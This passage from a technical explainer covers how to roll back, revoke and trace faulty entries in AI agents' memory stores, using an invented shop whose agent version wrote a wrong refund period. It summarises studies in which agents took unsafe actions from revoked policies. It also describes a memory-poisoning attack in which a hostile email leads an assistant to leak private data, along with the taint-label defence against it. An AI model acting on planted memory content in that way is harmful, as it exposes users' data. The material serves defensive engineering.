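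Dependencies are also harder to establish. Ordinary database logs record changes but usually not reads, so Retro and Warp needed their own recording systems. An agent's software can log which entries it put into a prompt, but the model may have relied on one of ten and ignored the rest. A dependency graph built from these logs would therefore mark many of A's entries as affected just because one of B's entries was in the prompt.

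Rerunning a conversation without the suspect entry might show whether the entry mattered, but a language model's output is usually partly random, so two runs with the same prompt can differ. Kim and colleagues had a simpler version of this problem with Retro. After Retro removed an attacker's account, rerunning the command that had created a legitimate user's account would have given that user a different ID number. Retro would then have had to rerun everything the user had done since, so the team added special handling to keep the original number.

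Warp handles such differences by reusing the recorded results of functions that return the time or a random number. Developers could likewise store a model's replies and reuse them whenever the prompt is unchanged. Stored replies wouldn't help with the conversations that most need repair, because removing a wrong entry changes the prompt and the model must write a new reply. If the software treated every change in wording as a changed result, it would also rerun later conversations that the refund error didn't affect.

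Chandra and colleagues accept that a repair may introduce unrelated differences. When a program behaves unpredictably, Warp produces one of several possible repaired states and guarantees only that the attack's effects are gone. A shop could likewise tolerate notes with different wording. But Warp's guarantee depends on the corrected code blocking the original fault every time, and nobody can promise that version A will make no mistakes of its own when it rereads the conversations behind 5,000 entries.

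When a conversation is rerun, the customer's recorded replies also may not fit the agent's new answers. A customer offered 60 days to return an item might have written "Thanks, I'll send it back next month", which no longer fits if the rerun agent offers 30. Warp saves conflicts like this for users to resolve at their next login, which worked when at most three users had one. A shop can hardly ask thousands of customers to revise what they told a support agent. It would do better to extract the facts they gave, such as addresses and order numbers, from the original messages without continuing the dialogue.

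## What kind of memory store can be returned to an earlier state?

An operator can return a memory store to an earlier state only if the store kept enough of its past before the fault occurred. Suppose the invented shop's store has an entry giving the refund period as 30 days, and version B overwrites it with 60 on day 3 of the trial. An ordinary database table now contains only the 60. Four designs would still contain the 30:

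| Design | What it keeps | How the shop gets the 30 days back |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots | A copy of the whole store from the night before | Load the copy in place of the live store |
| Append-only log | A record of every change, in order | Rebuild the store from the log, stopping before B's change |
| Bitemporal store | Both facts, each with its dates | Search the store as it stood on day 2 |
| Git repository | A commit with the old and new text | Reverse that commit, or go back to an earlier one |

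### Snapshots and append-only logs

Snapshots are the easiest to restore, but the shop can go back only to moments when it took one. With nightly copies, the shop has to return to the end of day 2 to recover the 30, and this also discards everything customers said on day 3 before B made its mistake.

An append-only log lets the operator choose the restore point more exactly than snapshots do, because the operator can stop the rebuild just before any change. Point-in-time recovery combines the two by starting from a snapshot and replaying only the changes logged after it, which avoids replaying the whole log.

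If the log also records which version made each change, the shop can replay the log without B's writes. This brings back the 30-day entry but leaves A's 60 wrong entries in place, as deleting everything B wrote would.

### ChronoMem: a new version for every write

The most direct experiment on restoring agent memory comes from Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, who added version control to agents built with Google's ADK. Their system combines a log with snapshots. Each time the agent saves something, ChronoMem does the following in a single transaction:

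1. It adds the change to an append-only log.
2. It copies the agent's whole memory into a new snapshot.
3. It saves a short description of what changed.
4. It moves a pointer called HEAD to the new version.

ChronoMem stores an agent's memory as a series of versions, and the agent reads only the version that HEAD points to. To roll back, ChronoMem loads an older snapshot, moves HEAD to it and deletes all later versions. The agent can then no longer access anything it saved after that snapshot.

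Copying everything on every write makes a restore fast but uses a lot of storage. If the shop's store held 100,000 entries before the trial, the 25,000 new writes would produce 25,000 snapshots containing about 2.8 billion entries in total. Ten nightly snapshots would contain about 1.1 million. ChronoMem keeps a separate history for each user, so its snapshots would normally be much smaller, but the shop would have to roll back each affected customer's memory separately.

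Users can also ask for a rollback in plain language, such as "go back to before I told you about the Paris trip". ChronoMem compares the request with the saved descriptions, once by shared words and once by similarity of meaning, and ranks the versions each way. It then gives each version a combined score:

score = 1 / (60 + rank by words) + 1 / (60 + rank by meaning)

A version that ranks third by both words and meaning scores 0.0317. One that ranks first by words but tenth by meaning scores 0.0307, so the formula gives the higher score to the version that does fairly well in both. A separate model then compares the best candidates with the request and picks one.

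Su and colleagues tested this on two collections of long conversations, LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench. The agent took in an entire conversation and then received a request, with no date or version number, to return to an earlier point. ChronoMem picked exactly the right version in 20.5% of LoCoMo cases, and the right version was among its top five candidates in 38.9%. On MemoryAgentBench, it picked exactly the right version in 33.4% of cases according to the results table, but 39.4% according to the paper's text.

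These rates are too low for an automatic undo, especially because ChronoMem deletes later versions, including the one the user wanted if it goes back too far. A safer product would show the user several candidate versions and let them confirm the right one. The shop has an easier task, since it knows when B went live and can give ChronoMem the exact version number.

The team then tested whether the agent could answer questions as though the later part of the conversation had never happened. The table gives the results for the model Llama-3.1-8B. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer, where 100% is a perfect match.

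| Method | LoCoMo (F1, %) | MemoryAgentBench (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to act as if rolled back | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Give it the whole history with the same instruction | 19.3 | 21.3 |
| Retrieve similar past entries | 28.9 | 35.5 |
| Restore a snapshot with ChronoMem | 36.1 | 53.8 |

The methods ranked in the same order with two other small models. The near-zero scores in the first row may partly reflect how little of the conversation the model had. The second row is a fairer test of whether a model can ignore what it has seen, and the result was still poor. An operator who leaves B's entries in the store and adds "disregard anything written during the trial" to the prompt should therefore not expect the instruction to work well.

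ChronoMem chose the versions itself in this test, so restoring a version specified by an operator would probably work better than 36.1% suggests. But the test counts an answer as correct if it reflects nothing after the restore point. The shop wants A to forget the refund error but remember the new addresses, which the experiment did not measure.

Two other limits matter for a live service. ChronoMem updates any external search index only after restoring the main store, and it doesn't guarantee that the update will succeed. If the update fails, the index may still contain notes that the restored memory does not, until someone runs the update again. Su and colleagues also did not test many users saving and rolling back at once, as they would with a busy support agent.

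### Bitemporal stores: two timelines for each fact

A bitemporal store tracks when something is true in the world separately from when the system records it. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) calls these valid time and transaction time, and gives as an example Graphiti, the open-source engine behind the commercial memory service Zep. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) describe that service in detail in *Zep*. Ding and colleagues list another system, Engram, that keeps the same two timelines and can retrieve facts as of a chosen date.

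Graphiti organises memory as a graph with three layers. The bottom layer holds episodes, which are the original messages or documents. The middle layer holds entities (people, companies, products) and the facts that connect them, which a language model extracts from the episodes. The top layer groups closely connected entities into communities and summarises each group. Links between episodes and facts run in both directions, so an operator can look up the message behind a fact or all the facts drawn from a message. Rasmussen and colleagues did not test these links, only how well an agent recalled past conversations. Zep scored 94.8% on one recall benchmark, against 93.4% for an earlier system.

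Zep's *Facts* describes four timestamps for each fact. `valid_at` and `invalid_at` give the period when the fact applied in the world, `created_at` gives the time Zep recorded it, and `expired_at` gives the time Zep marked it as invalid.

Suppose the shop has had a 30-day refund period since 1 January and tries out version B in June. On day 3, B states that the period is 60 days. Graphiti uses a language model to compare the new fact with related ones and, on finding a contradiction, gives priority to the newer information. It therefore closes the correct fact, but keeps it in the graph. On day 12, after withdrawing B, an employee adds a message explaining that the period has been 30 days since 1 January. Under the rule that Rasmussen and colleagues describe, the dates should then look like this:

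| Fact | `valid_at` | `invalid_at` | `created_at` | `expired_at` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days (original) | 1 January | Day 3 | 1 January | Day 3 |
| 60 days (from B) | Day 3 | 1 January | Day 3 | Day 12 |
| 30 days (correction) | 1 January | Blank | Day 12 | Blank |

Graphiti ends a contradicted fact when the new one begins, so B's fact has an end date earlier than its start date and doesn't apply to any day.

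The shop can now ask two different questions about day 5:

- **What was true on day 5?** This query looks for facts with a `valid_at` on or before day 5 and an `invalid_at` that is either blank or later than day 5. Only the correction qualifies, so the answer is 30 days.
- **What did the store say on day 5?** This query applies the same test to `created_at` and `expired_at`. Zep had already marked the original fact as invalid and had not yet received the correction, so the answer is 60 days.

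The shop can use the first answer to check whether a refund decision was right, and the second to understand why A approved a refund on day 5 for a 45-day-old order. Zep's *Searching the Graph* documents date filters that can express both queries.

The first query works only if the correction includes its own start date. If the employee had written just "The refund period is 30 days", Zep would have dated the new fact from the message, on day 12. B's fact would then run from day 3 to day 12, and both queries would return 60, as if that had been the real policy for nine days.

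A language model infers the validity dates, so they can also be wrong even when the message contains no mistakes. Zep's *More accurate fact validity dates* describes a change that stopped the service from marking facts as invalid because of soft deadlines. Zep also warns that the dates do not establish that a fact is true.

Neither query changes the store. To make A behave as if the trial had never happened, the shop would have to either filter every search by date, or remove the facts recorded since day 1 and reopen the older facts they had closed. Zep's date filters apply only to facts, so another kind of search could still give the agent a summary that mentions the 60 days.

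### Git repositories

Git, the version control system most programmers use for source code, stores files with a history of commits. Each commit records a set of changes, their author and the time. Letta's *MemFS* explains that all agents on Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory, keep their memories as files in a Git repository.

Git can undo changes with a reset or a revert. A reset returns the files to an earlier commit and drops the later commits from the current history. A revert adds a new commit that reverses one earlier commit and leaves the rest in place. If B saved the refund rule in its own commit, the shop can revert that commit and keep everything that came afterwards. If B saved the rule and a customer's new address in the same commit, the revert removes both. If someone has since edited the same lines, Git reports a conflict for a person or program to resolve.

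Automatic memory maintenance can interfere with a revert. Letta's *Context Repositories* describes a background process that reviews recent conversations in a separate working copy and merges the results automatically. If that process read B's conversations before the revert, it could merge the refund rule back in afterwards. Another process reorganises the memory into 15 to 25 files, splitting some and merging others. Reverting a commit from before the reorganisation would often cause conflicts, because the text has moved.

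Unsynchronised copies are another risk. Edits to a Letta agent's memory stay on the computer where the agent runs until it commits and pushes them, so a machine that was offline during the cleanup could later push one of B's notes. The shop should stop background jobs and check for unpushed changes before reverting anything. For agents that run only locally, Letta leaves backups to the user.

Using Git does not seem to make an agent less accurate. In *GitOfThoughts*, Shekar, H S and Krishnan (2026) gave a model 500 maths problems and compared several ways of storing worked examples. The model solved 65.8% with a Git store, 68.2% with a vector database and 66.6% with no memory, differences small enough to be due to chance. In a smaller test, Git took 15 milliseconds to write and 48 to read, while the vector database took 30 to write and 20 to read. These delays are short compared with the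 time a language model takes to reply.

The same paper acknowledges that a plain log with text search would provide much of what Git does. Git's main advantage is merging. When Shekar and colleagues combined two agents' memories containing contradictory lessons, Git reported conflicts, whereas joining the files kept both lessons without warning. But Git compares text, not meaning, so if B puts "60 days" in a new file, Git can merge it without reporting a conflict even when another file contains "30 days".

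A repository also needs a search index, and restoring one does not automatically restore the other. *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (Guo, 2026) describes Rekal, a memory tool for programming agents that keeps the original session records in Git and regenerates the index from them. An operator who restored the records could rebuild the index to match, avoiding the mismatch that ChronoMem allows. Rekal also shares an agent's records with the team only after the related code has been merged into the main branch, normally after review. Guo, who developed Rekal, tested how well it finds past sessions but not how well it recovers from a fault.

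### Revisions of single entries

Google Cloud's Memory Bank, a memory service for agents, can roll back a single entry. It saves a new revision whenever an entry changes. For automatically generated memories, the revision also includes the information the service extracted before merging it with the existing text. This helps an operator see whether B said something false or the merge introduced the error.

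Revisions expire after 365 days by default, which gives most shops plenty of time. Deleted entries are a bigger problem, because their revisions remain accessible for only 48 hours. Memory Bank can delete an entry automatically when new information seems to invalidate it. If B's claim led Memory Bank to delete the 30-day entry on day 3, the shop could recover that entry only until day 5, but it doesn't withdraw B until day 10.

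Per-entry revisions suit a limited repair better than a whole-store restore, because rolling back one entry leaves the others unchanged. But a single entry can combine information from several conversations. If the agent added the wrong refund period to an entry after one conversation and a customer's new address after a later one, returning the entry to its state before the error would also remove the address.

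To return the entire store to an earlier date, the shop would need a script that restores every entry to its last revision before the trial and deletes entries that didn't exist then. While the script runs, agents could read a mixture of old and new entries, so the shop should pause them first. Memory Bank helps a little by returning a reference to the previous revision each time it generates an update or deletion. If the shop saves those references, it will have a list of what to undo.

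Anthropic's version history could support a similar script. According to Anthropic's *Versions de mémoire*, every change to a memory adds a version that records who made the change, and these versions remain after someone deletes the memory. Anthropic keeps them for at least a set retention period, unless someone deletes the whole store. This avoids the 48-hour problem. The script could find the versions with a call, described in Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, that lists them across a store.

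### Branches across several databases

Many agents, like those that use Mem0, keep text and embeddings in separate databases. If the shop restores the text to day 2 but the embeddings only to day 4, a search can return a reference to an entry that no longer exists. This can happen even if each database's restore function works correctly.

*CHRONOS* (Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, unrelated to ChronoMem, that creates branches covering several databases at once. A branch starts with the same contents as its parent, and changes made in it stay invisible elsewhere until someone merges them. Chronos works with three relational databases, the vector database Qdrant and a file system, and it creates branches without copying the data.

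It does this by tagging each record with a range of numbers. Suppose the shop's refund entry says 30 days and has the range 1–99. When the shop creates a branch for version B, Chronos gives that branch the numbers 2–49 and gives the main branch 50–99. It reserves the number 1 for the state at the moment of branching. B's branch reads whatever covers the number 2, and the main branch reads whatever covers 50. At first both see the same entry. If B changes the period to 60 days, Chronos splits the entry:

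| Range | Refund period | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days | Nobody directly; Chronos uses it to compare changes in a merge |
| 2–49 | 60 days | Version B |
| 50–99 | 30 days | Version A |

If the shop had set this up before the trial, it could have withdrawn B by deleting one branch, and A would never have copied the error into 60 entries of its own. But A would also have missed everything customers told B, as it would with separate memory resources on AWS.

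The shop could reduce that problem by reviewing B's entries each day and merging the good ones. Chronos first writes the merged changes to every database but keeps them hidden, then makes them all visible with one update to a central record. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 32 simulated agents that each added a report, a database record and a search entry to a shared branch. Chronos finished in 378 seconds without exposing an incomplete merge. Running the agents one at a time also kept the data consistent but took 6,876 seconds. When the agents merged their changes without coordination, only 10 of the 32 finished without a violation.

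The protection works only if every program accesses the data through Chronos, which made the tested databases 1.12 to 1.75 times slower than versions without branching. Chronos also leaves the application to handle conflicts of meaning, so a reviewer who overlooks a 60-day entry can still merge it. Deleting B's branch afterward would not remove the entry from the main branch.

### Valid entries made after the restore point

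In any design, restoring the whole store discards the valid entries made after the restore point. If the shop goes back to the day before B's release, it loses 24,600 of them. If B made its first refund error on day 3, the shop could go back to the end of day 2 instead, but it would still lose 19,600. Each additional day before the shop notices the problem adds roughly 2,500.

Losing a few days of general lessons in a restore might do little harm. Shekar and colleagues found that stored examples improved a model's accuracy only when a new problem closely resembled an old one. Losing a customer's new address or a promise made to her matters more, because the agent cannot work these out again. If B told a customer on day 6 that she had 60 days to return a coat, the restore removes the agent's record of that conversation along with the error. When she writes again on day 40, A will refuse the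 refund without any information about why she expected one.

The shop can limit the damage by saving a snapshot of the current store before it restores the old one. It can then search the snapshot for addresses, account changes and promises, check them, and add them to the restored store. With ChronoMem, the snapshot has to be kept outside the system because the rollback deletes the later versions.

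## Does marking an entry invalid stop agents from using it?

The invented shop could mark the 400 wrong entries as invalid and keep the other 24,600, instead of restoring the whole memory store. The mark is a field in each entry's database record, and it affects what version A tells customers only if the search software checks that field before passing entries to the model.

### Soft revocation, quarantine and deletion

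Soft revocation means marking an entry invalid while keeping it in the store, as Graphiti does with contradicted facts. Quarantine also hides the entry from the agent's searches. *EvoGraph-Mem* (2026), for example, marks each lesson an agent has learned as active or archived. Agents can retrieve only active lessons, but archived ones stay in the store for audits and for tracing edits. Deletion removes the entry from the store.

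| Method | Can a search return the entry? | What an auditor can still see | How to reverse a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft revocation | Yes, unless the search filters by status | The text, its dates and the mark | Clear the mark |
| Quarantine | No | The text, its dates and the mark | Release the entry |
| Deletion | No | Whatever a log, backup or version history kept | Recover the entry from one of these |

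According to Mem0's *memory expiration*, ordinary searches skip an expired memory, but an employee who knows its ID can still fetch it, and clearing the expiry date makes it searchable again. A memory stays visible throughout its expiry date, so one set to expire today still appears in searches until midnight UTC. Mem0 also treats a memory with a malformed expiry date as valid, so the shop should run a test search after the cleanup.

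Hiding entries makes it harder for an agent to answer questions about what changed. *Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) reports that a memory store called FR-Bank passed only 5% of questions about retracted plans when its search hid inactive records. If a customer asks why the shop promised her 60 days, an employee may need to look in the quarantine to find out.

### Testing revoked policies in five memory systems

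*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether agents still act on policies that an organisation has replaced. The tests used the memory systems Graphiti, Zep, Mem0, LangMem and cognee. In each of nine scenarios, an old policy permitted a harmful action and its replacement prohibited it. One old policy allowed staff to send personal data to outside vendors.

The researchers asked an ordinary question about the subject, and the memory system returned the most similar records. The agent saw the records' text but not their dates or status, then chose between a safe and an unsafe action. Nine models each attempted every scenario ten times, for a total of 810 trials per configuration.

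The team loaded the policies in two ways. Where the system allowed it, they wrote both records directly, using the system's own way of replacing or expiring the old one. They also supplied ordinary text describing the change and left the system to work out that the old policy no longer applied. The systems failed in three ways:

- Mem0, LangMem and cognee never recorded the revocation when they received ordinary text. They stored both policies in all nine scenarios and marked neither as revoked.
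- Zep recorded the revocation in six of the nine scenarios but left the status out of its search results, so the application couldn't filter by it.
- Graphiti showed the status to the application but returned revoked records anyway. Mem0 did the same after the researchers switched off its default filter.

The Zep result is for its Community Edition and may not apply to the commercial service, which documents date filters.

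The main measurements come from Graphiti and the altered Mem0 configuration, because these returned records that definitely carried a revocation mark. Agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%), with 358 on Graphiti and 341 on Mem0. In every scenario, the search ranked the revoked policy above its replacement. Shen and colleagues suggest this happened because old policies tended to use more absolute wording.

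With the same data and Mem0's default filter on, agents took no unsafe actions in 810 trials. Mem0 therefore did enforce revocation by default once a record had an expiry mark, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that no system does. However, it failed to add the mark when ordinary text described the change.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) also found that marking a fact invalid in Graphiti did not ensure that search ranked the current fact first. The test used facts that had changed over time, such as which team an athlete played for. Graphiti marked 157 of 179 outdated facts as invalid, but its default search put the current fact first for only 34.7% of questions. Ranking valid facts ahead of invalid ones raised this to 83.3%.

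### Instructions, output checks and retrieval filters

Shen and colleagues compared several defences on the two configurations that returned revoked records:

| Defence | Trials with an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Instruction to ignore superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Filter on the agent's chosen action | 18.1% |
| Filter on the records retrieved | 0% |

The instruction helped little because nothing in the prompt showed which policy had been superseded. The output filter did better, but the researchers had given it the text of the revoked policies, which they consider an advantage no real deployment would have. A shop that has already found the 60-day error could give its filter the same information, though the filter in the experiment still let many unsafe actions through.

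A more capable model wasn't necessarily safer. Gemini-2.5-Flash took the unsafe action in 60% of trials and Grok-4-Fast in 15%, although the researchers put both in the same capability tier. The scenario mattered more, with agents choosing the unsafe action in 81% of trials when the system prompt had no rule against it and 12.9% when it did. The trials with and without a rule covered different situations, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. Still, putting "The refund period is 30 days" in A's prompt would be a sensible temporary measure for the shop.

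Showing dates beside retrieved facts can also help, though Shen and colleagues did not test this. In one of Murshed's tests, the search put the current fact first but usually returned older versions too. A 14-billion-parameter model answered 32.7% of questions correctly without dates and 98.3% with them. But dates would initially mislead version A, because B's 60-day entries are newer than the correct 30-day entry.

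A retrieval filter has to cover every agent that reads the store. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues had one agent carry out a task and asked a second agent, which searched the store with its own question, what the policy required. In 341 of the 354 cases where the first agent chose the unsafe action, the second agreed with it because its search had returned the same revoked policy. Filtering both agents' searches eliminated the problem.

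### Why provenance checks miss revoked entries

A provenance check establishes where an entry came from, for example by verifying a signature added when someone saved it. The revoked policies in Shen and colleagues' study would pass this check, because the organisation wrote them and they were legitimate at the time. Detecting that a policy has been revoked requires a validity check at retrieval, which tests whether the entry still applies.

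An agent may not check a memory's source even when the memory links to it. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026), agents inherited six memories and could look up the sources of two. One memory described a restriction that a later record had withdrawn. In the main run, agents checked that memory's source in about one in five episodes and followed the outdated restriction in 116 of 150. When the researchers used one of the two lookups to show agents that source, they made the decision supported by the current record in 145 of 150 episodes, up from 34.

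The agents could use the current information but usually didn't look for it. Filtering out invalid entries at retrieval doesn't depend on the agents looking, but it works only if the right entries have been marked.

### A guard for entries without marks

Shen and colleagues also built a guard between the agent and its memory store. It removes any retrieved record that the store has marked as revoked, then compares the rest in pairs. It treats two records as conflicting if they share at least 45% of the content words in the shorter one and also show signs of contradiction, such as opposite words or different quantities. The guard withholds the older record and reports the reason to the application. If it can't determine which is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

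An earlier version used search rank to settle such cases. On a store whose entries had no dates, it withheld the current policies and kept the revoked ones, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

Where the store exposed its marks, the final guard prevented every unsafe action. But it was reading the same field as the simpler retrieval filter, so this says little about its ability to detect conflicts. The tests in which systems received ordinary text are more informative:

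- On Mem0's two configurations, the guard reduced unsafe actions to zero, compared with 5 and 24 out of 810 under the retrieval filter.
- On Zep, unsafe actions fell only from 364 to 315. Zep had split policies across several records, and the guard caught 4 of the 14 revoked ones.
- On cognee, unsafe actions rose from 44 to 53, and on Graphiti they rose from 81 to 83.

The guard also withheld 22 of 132 current records across these tests, including 6 of 24 on Mem0 with its default filter off. Its conflict rule can mistake two valid statements about related subjects for a conflict. In the shop, it might flag "Customers may return shoes within 30 days" and "Customers may return gift cards within 14 days." Applications should log what the guard withholds so employees can correct any errors.

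### MemStrata's rule for replacing facts

MemStrata compares structured facts instead of looking for conflicting words. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, describes how this bitemporal store handles a new statement:

1. It extracts a subject, a relation and a value, such as "session timeout", "is" and "1800 seconds".
2. It looks for an active fact with the same subject and relation.
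3. If the values differ, it records an end date for the old fact and links it to the new one.
4. Future searches exclude the old fact, which remains in the store for audit.

Yadav chose this method because similarity scores don't separate contradictions from duplicates. On a scale where identical meaning scores 1, contradictions averaged 0.81 and duplicates 0.80. Changing "1800" to "3600" changes a statement's meaning but barely changes its wording, while a faithful paraphrase may change most of the words.

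The main tests gave each system an old statement and a new one, then asked for the current value. The table covers only the cases where the model had to answer. Plain search retrieves similar text without tracking which version is current.

| Subject | Plain search: correct | Plain search: outdated value | MemStrata: correct | MemStrata: outdated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 63.3% | 40% | 93.3% | 3.3% |
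| Configuration changes | 65% | 35% | 100% | 0% |
| Software version upgrades | 85% | 15% | 100% | 0% |
| Changes to programming interfaces | 65% | 35% | 95% | 0% |

The plain-search figures for code changes add up to more than 100%, probably because the automatic grader accepted some answers that contained the outdated value. Yadav's headline comparison shows a larger gap, with MemStrata at 95–100% accuracy and plain search at 20–43%. In that test the model could decline to answer, and with plain search it often did, so the forced-answer results are a better measure of how often each method leads to an outdated claim.

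Yadav also removed the replacement rule and kept every statement active. Average accuracy in the test that allowed refusals fell from 99% to 33%, close to the 32% for plain search. This is good evidence that the rule caused the improvement.

But the tests were narrow. Each subject had 20 or 30 scenarios, the old and new statements differed in only one value, and one small model answered all the questions. In looser prose, MemStrata extracted the facts in only about 44% of scenarios, and its accuracy was 62%, compared with 74% for a search system that used a language model to reorder its results. B's notes about refunds would be closer to this looser prose. Yadav both developed and tested MemStrata, so an independent test would be useful.

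### When the newest entry is wrong

Like Graphiti, MemStrata prioritizes the latest statement, and so does the guard when it can order two conflicting records by date. B's "60 days" would therefore replace the correct 30-day entry. A would then see only the wrong figure, whereas an unfiltered search might have returned both.

The shop can fix this with a dated correction, as in the Graphiti example, but one of B's notes might arrive after the correction. Murshed simulated this problem by making the older version of a fact arrive last in a quarter of cases. Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 72.9% when the system kept whatever arrived last, but stayed at 97.2% when it compared the statements' own dates.

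Some designs require more than recency for a new statement to replace an old one. In *DuplexLedger* (2026), a system for speech agents, a later statement can replace an active value only if the system classifies it as an update and its score passes a threshold. This would stop a passing mention from replacing a policy, but a confident claim by B could still be classified as an update. The shop could prevent that by accepting changes to the refund period only from authorised employees.

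A system can also mark an old entry invalid when both it and the new entry are true. *Ground Truth First* (2026) describes a memory system that stored a permanent allergy in a general health field. When the user caught a cold, the system treated the cold as the field's new value and marked the allergy invalid. An operator can reverse this mistake with soft revocation or quarantine, but a filter would hide the allergy until someone noticed the error.

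### Decisions that agents save after reading a revoked entry

A filter can hide a revoked policy but leave a decision based on it in the store. Shen and colleagues tested this on Graphiti by saving unsafe decisions as new memories and then giving related tasks to other agents.

The retrieval filter prevented every unsafe action when agents couldn't save their decisions. When the researchers wrote the decisions directly into the store, Graphiti kept all 356 as current records. With the filter on, the next agent took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs, and the third agent did so in 83.1%.

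The effect was much smaller when the decisions went through Graphiti's normal process for adding memories. Graphiti stored only 43 of the 358 decisions and marked 21 of those as superseded. With the filter on, later agents took the unsafe action in 7.5–12.8% of runs. An application that deliberately logs its agents' decisions would more closely resemble the direct test.

Version A's 60 wrong entries could survive a filter in the same way if the shop marks only the 340 that B wrote.

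## How can content written by a faulty version be traced?

Searching by author would find version B's 340 wrong entries but wouldn't separate version A's 60 wrong entries from its 19,940 others, because A is listed as the author of all of them. The shop can identify those 60 only if its software recorded which of B's entries A had read.

### What to record with each entry

The table shows a full provenance record for one of A's 60 entries, "Customer 204 has 60 days to return her lamp."

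| Field | Sample value | What it lets the shop find |
|---|---|---|
| Writer version | Support agent A | Everything that one release wrote |
| Prompt and tool versions | Prompt 31, `lookup_order` 4 | Entries made with one faulty component |
| Session | 8812 | The conversation behind the entry |
| Time | Day 6, 14:05 | Entries from before or after a change |
| Sources read | Customer message 3, order 733 | Original material to check the entry against |
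| Parent entries | Entry 2 (B's refund rule) | Other entries that may have passed on an error |

Sources are material from outside the store, such as messages and tool results, while parents are entries that were already in it. Here the sources are accurate and the error came from the parent. If a separate model extracts memories from conversations, as on AWS, the record should include that model's version too.

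*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory layer that saves much of this. Each entry records its writer, its time, its parent entries, and hashes of the source data and the prompt. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from data, can confirm that a saved prompt is the original but cannot recreate a prompt that nobody kept. MemLineage has no fields for the release, prompt or tool versions, so the shop would have to add them. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying an agent's identity to its builder and the code it runs, which would prevent two releases from sharing a name.

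The software around the agent should fill in these fields, because a model asked to list an entry's parents could leave some out. MemLineage keeps the results of the agent's latest memory search and treats them as possible parents of the next entry. But results from an earlier search may still be in the conversation, so recording everything in the prompt is safer.

### How a label passes to derived entries

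A taint label is a mark on an entry that passes to whatever an agent derives from it. The usual formal treatment goes back to Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice model of information flow, in which labels have an order and any group of labels has a join. The join is the lowest label that is at least as high as every label in the group. With only two labels, clean (0) and tainted (1), the join is simply the maximum. For an entry e with parents p₁ to pₙ:

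label(e) = max(own(e), label(p₁), …, label(pₙ))

Here own(e) is 1 if B wrote entry e and 0 otherwise. An entry is therefore tainted if B wrote it or if at least one of its parents is tainted. The same rule applies to the parents, so any entry descended from one B wrote is tainted, however many steps separate them.

Here is the rule applied to six entries:

| Entry | Text | Writer | Parents | Calculation | Label |
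|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Customer 118 has moved to 12 Mill Lane." | A | None | 0 | Clean |
| 2 | "Customers have 60 days to return goods." | B | None | 1 | Tainted |
| 3 | "Customer 204 has 60 days to return her lamp." | A | 2 | max(0, 1) = 1 | Tainted |
| 4 | "Send customer 118's parcels to 12 Mill Lane." | A | 1 | max(0, 0) = 0 | Clean |
| 5 | "Lamp: 60 days to return. Customer 118: deliver to Mill Lane." | A | 3, 4 | max(0, 1, 0) = 1 | Tainted |
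| 6 | "Parcel 915 went to 12 Mill Lane." | A | 5 | max(0, 1) = 1 | Tainted |

A search for B's entries finds only entry 2. The labels also find entries 3 and 5, which repeat the error. But they also mark entry 6, whose content is correct, because A read the whole summary even though it used only the address.

A taint label therefore shows that an error could have reached an entry, but someone still has to decide whether to remove the entry. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents' behaviour, similarly distinguishes what influenced an output from the evidence that supports it. The distinction matters because a false memory can cause an action without justifying it.

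The opposite mistake, marking an affected entry as clean, is harder to notice. If the software had failed to record that entry 3 came from entry 2, the rule would have marked entries 3, 5 and 6 as clean.

### Labelling whole sessions

One way to avoid missing a parent is to stop asking which entry influenced which. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, tested a policy of this kind on a simulated email assistant. They wanted to stop content from a hostile email entering the assistant's memory and later making it send private information to the attacker. The policy has four rules:

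1. Every session starts clean.
2. A session becomes tainted when the agent reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted entry, and it stays tainted until it ends.
3. Each new entry takes the session's current label.
4. The agent cannot send email from a tainted session.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro and no defence, the attack succeeded in 80–100% of runs, depending on the type of memory, even after 100 ordinary sessions in between. With the policy in place, it never succeeded. Das and colleagues also prove that it cannot succeed under these rules, as long as the software passes on every label. The proof doesn't cover cases where an agent saves tainted content as a clean entry.

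The policy also blocked useful work. The researchers tested seven kinds of ordinary task, and the assistant failed completely at two that required it to send an email. The policy lowered average success across all seven from 99% to 71% when the assistant used a memory that searched past conversations.

That loss comes from the fourth rule, which the shop doesn't need for tracing. The first three would still mark too much. If A retrieves one of B's entries, everything A writes for the rest of the session becomes tainted, including a customer's new address.

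The labels can also spread quickly. Suppose A retrieves ten random entries per session. If 1% of the store is tainted, about 10% of A's sessions become tainted. At 10%, about 65% do. Real searches favour entries on the same subject, which would slow the spread to unrelated conversations. But a general customer profile could still carry the label from one subject to another.

Das and colleagues measured leaks and completed tasks, but not how many harmless entries received a tainted label. Their results therefore support using session labels to block actions, but don't show how much the labels would narrow a cleanup.

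### Labelling single entries

Labelling entries individually can leave the new address clean if the software correctly identifies which parents contributed to each entry. MemLineage gives each parent a weight between 0 and 1 for its influence on a new entry. Its four labels range from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and the new entry takes the highest label among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold, τ.

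Ouyang and Hou describe three ways to set the weights:

- The software gives a weight of 1 to every entry the agent retrieved. This marks the most entries, but is least likely to miss a parent.
- A second language model estimates how much each parent influenced the new entry.
- The software reads the agent model's attention values, which indicate how strongly it drew on each part of the prompt. This requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers have not yet tested it.

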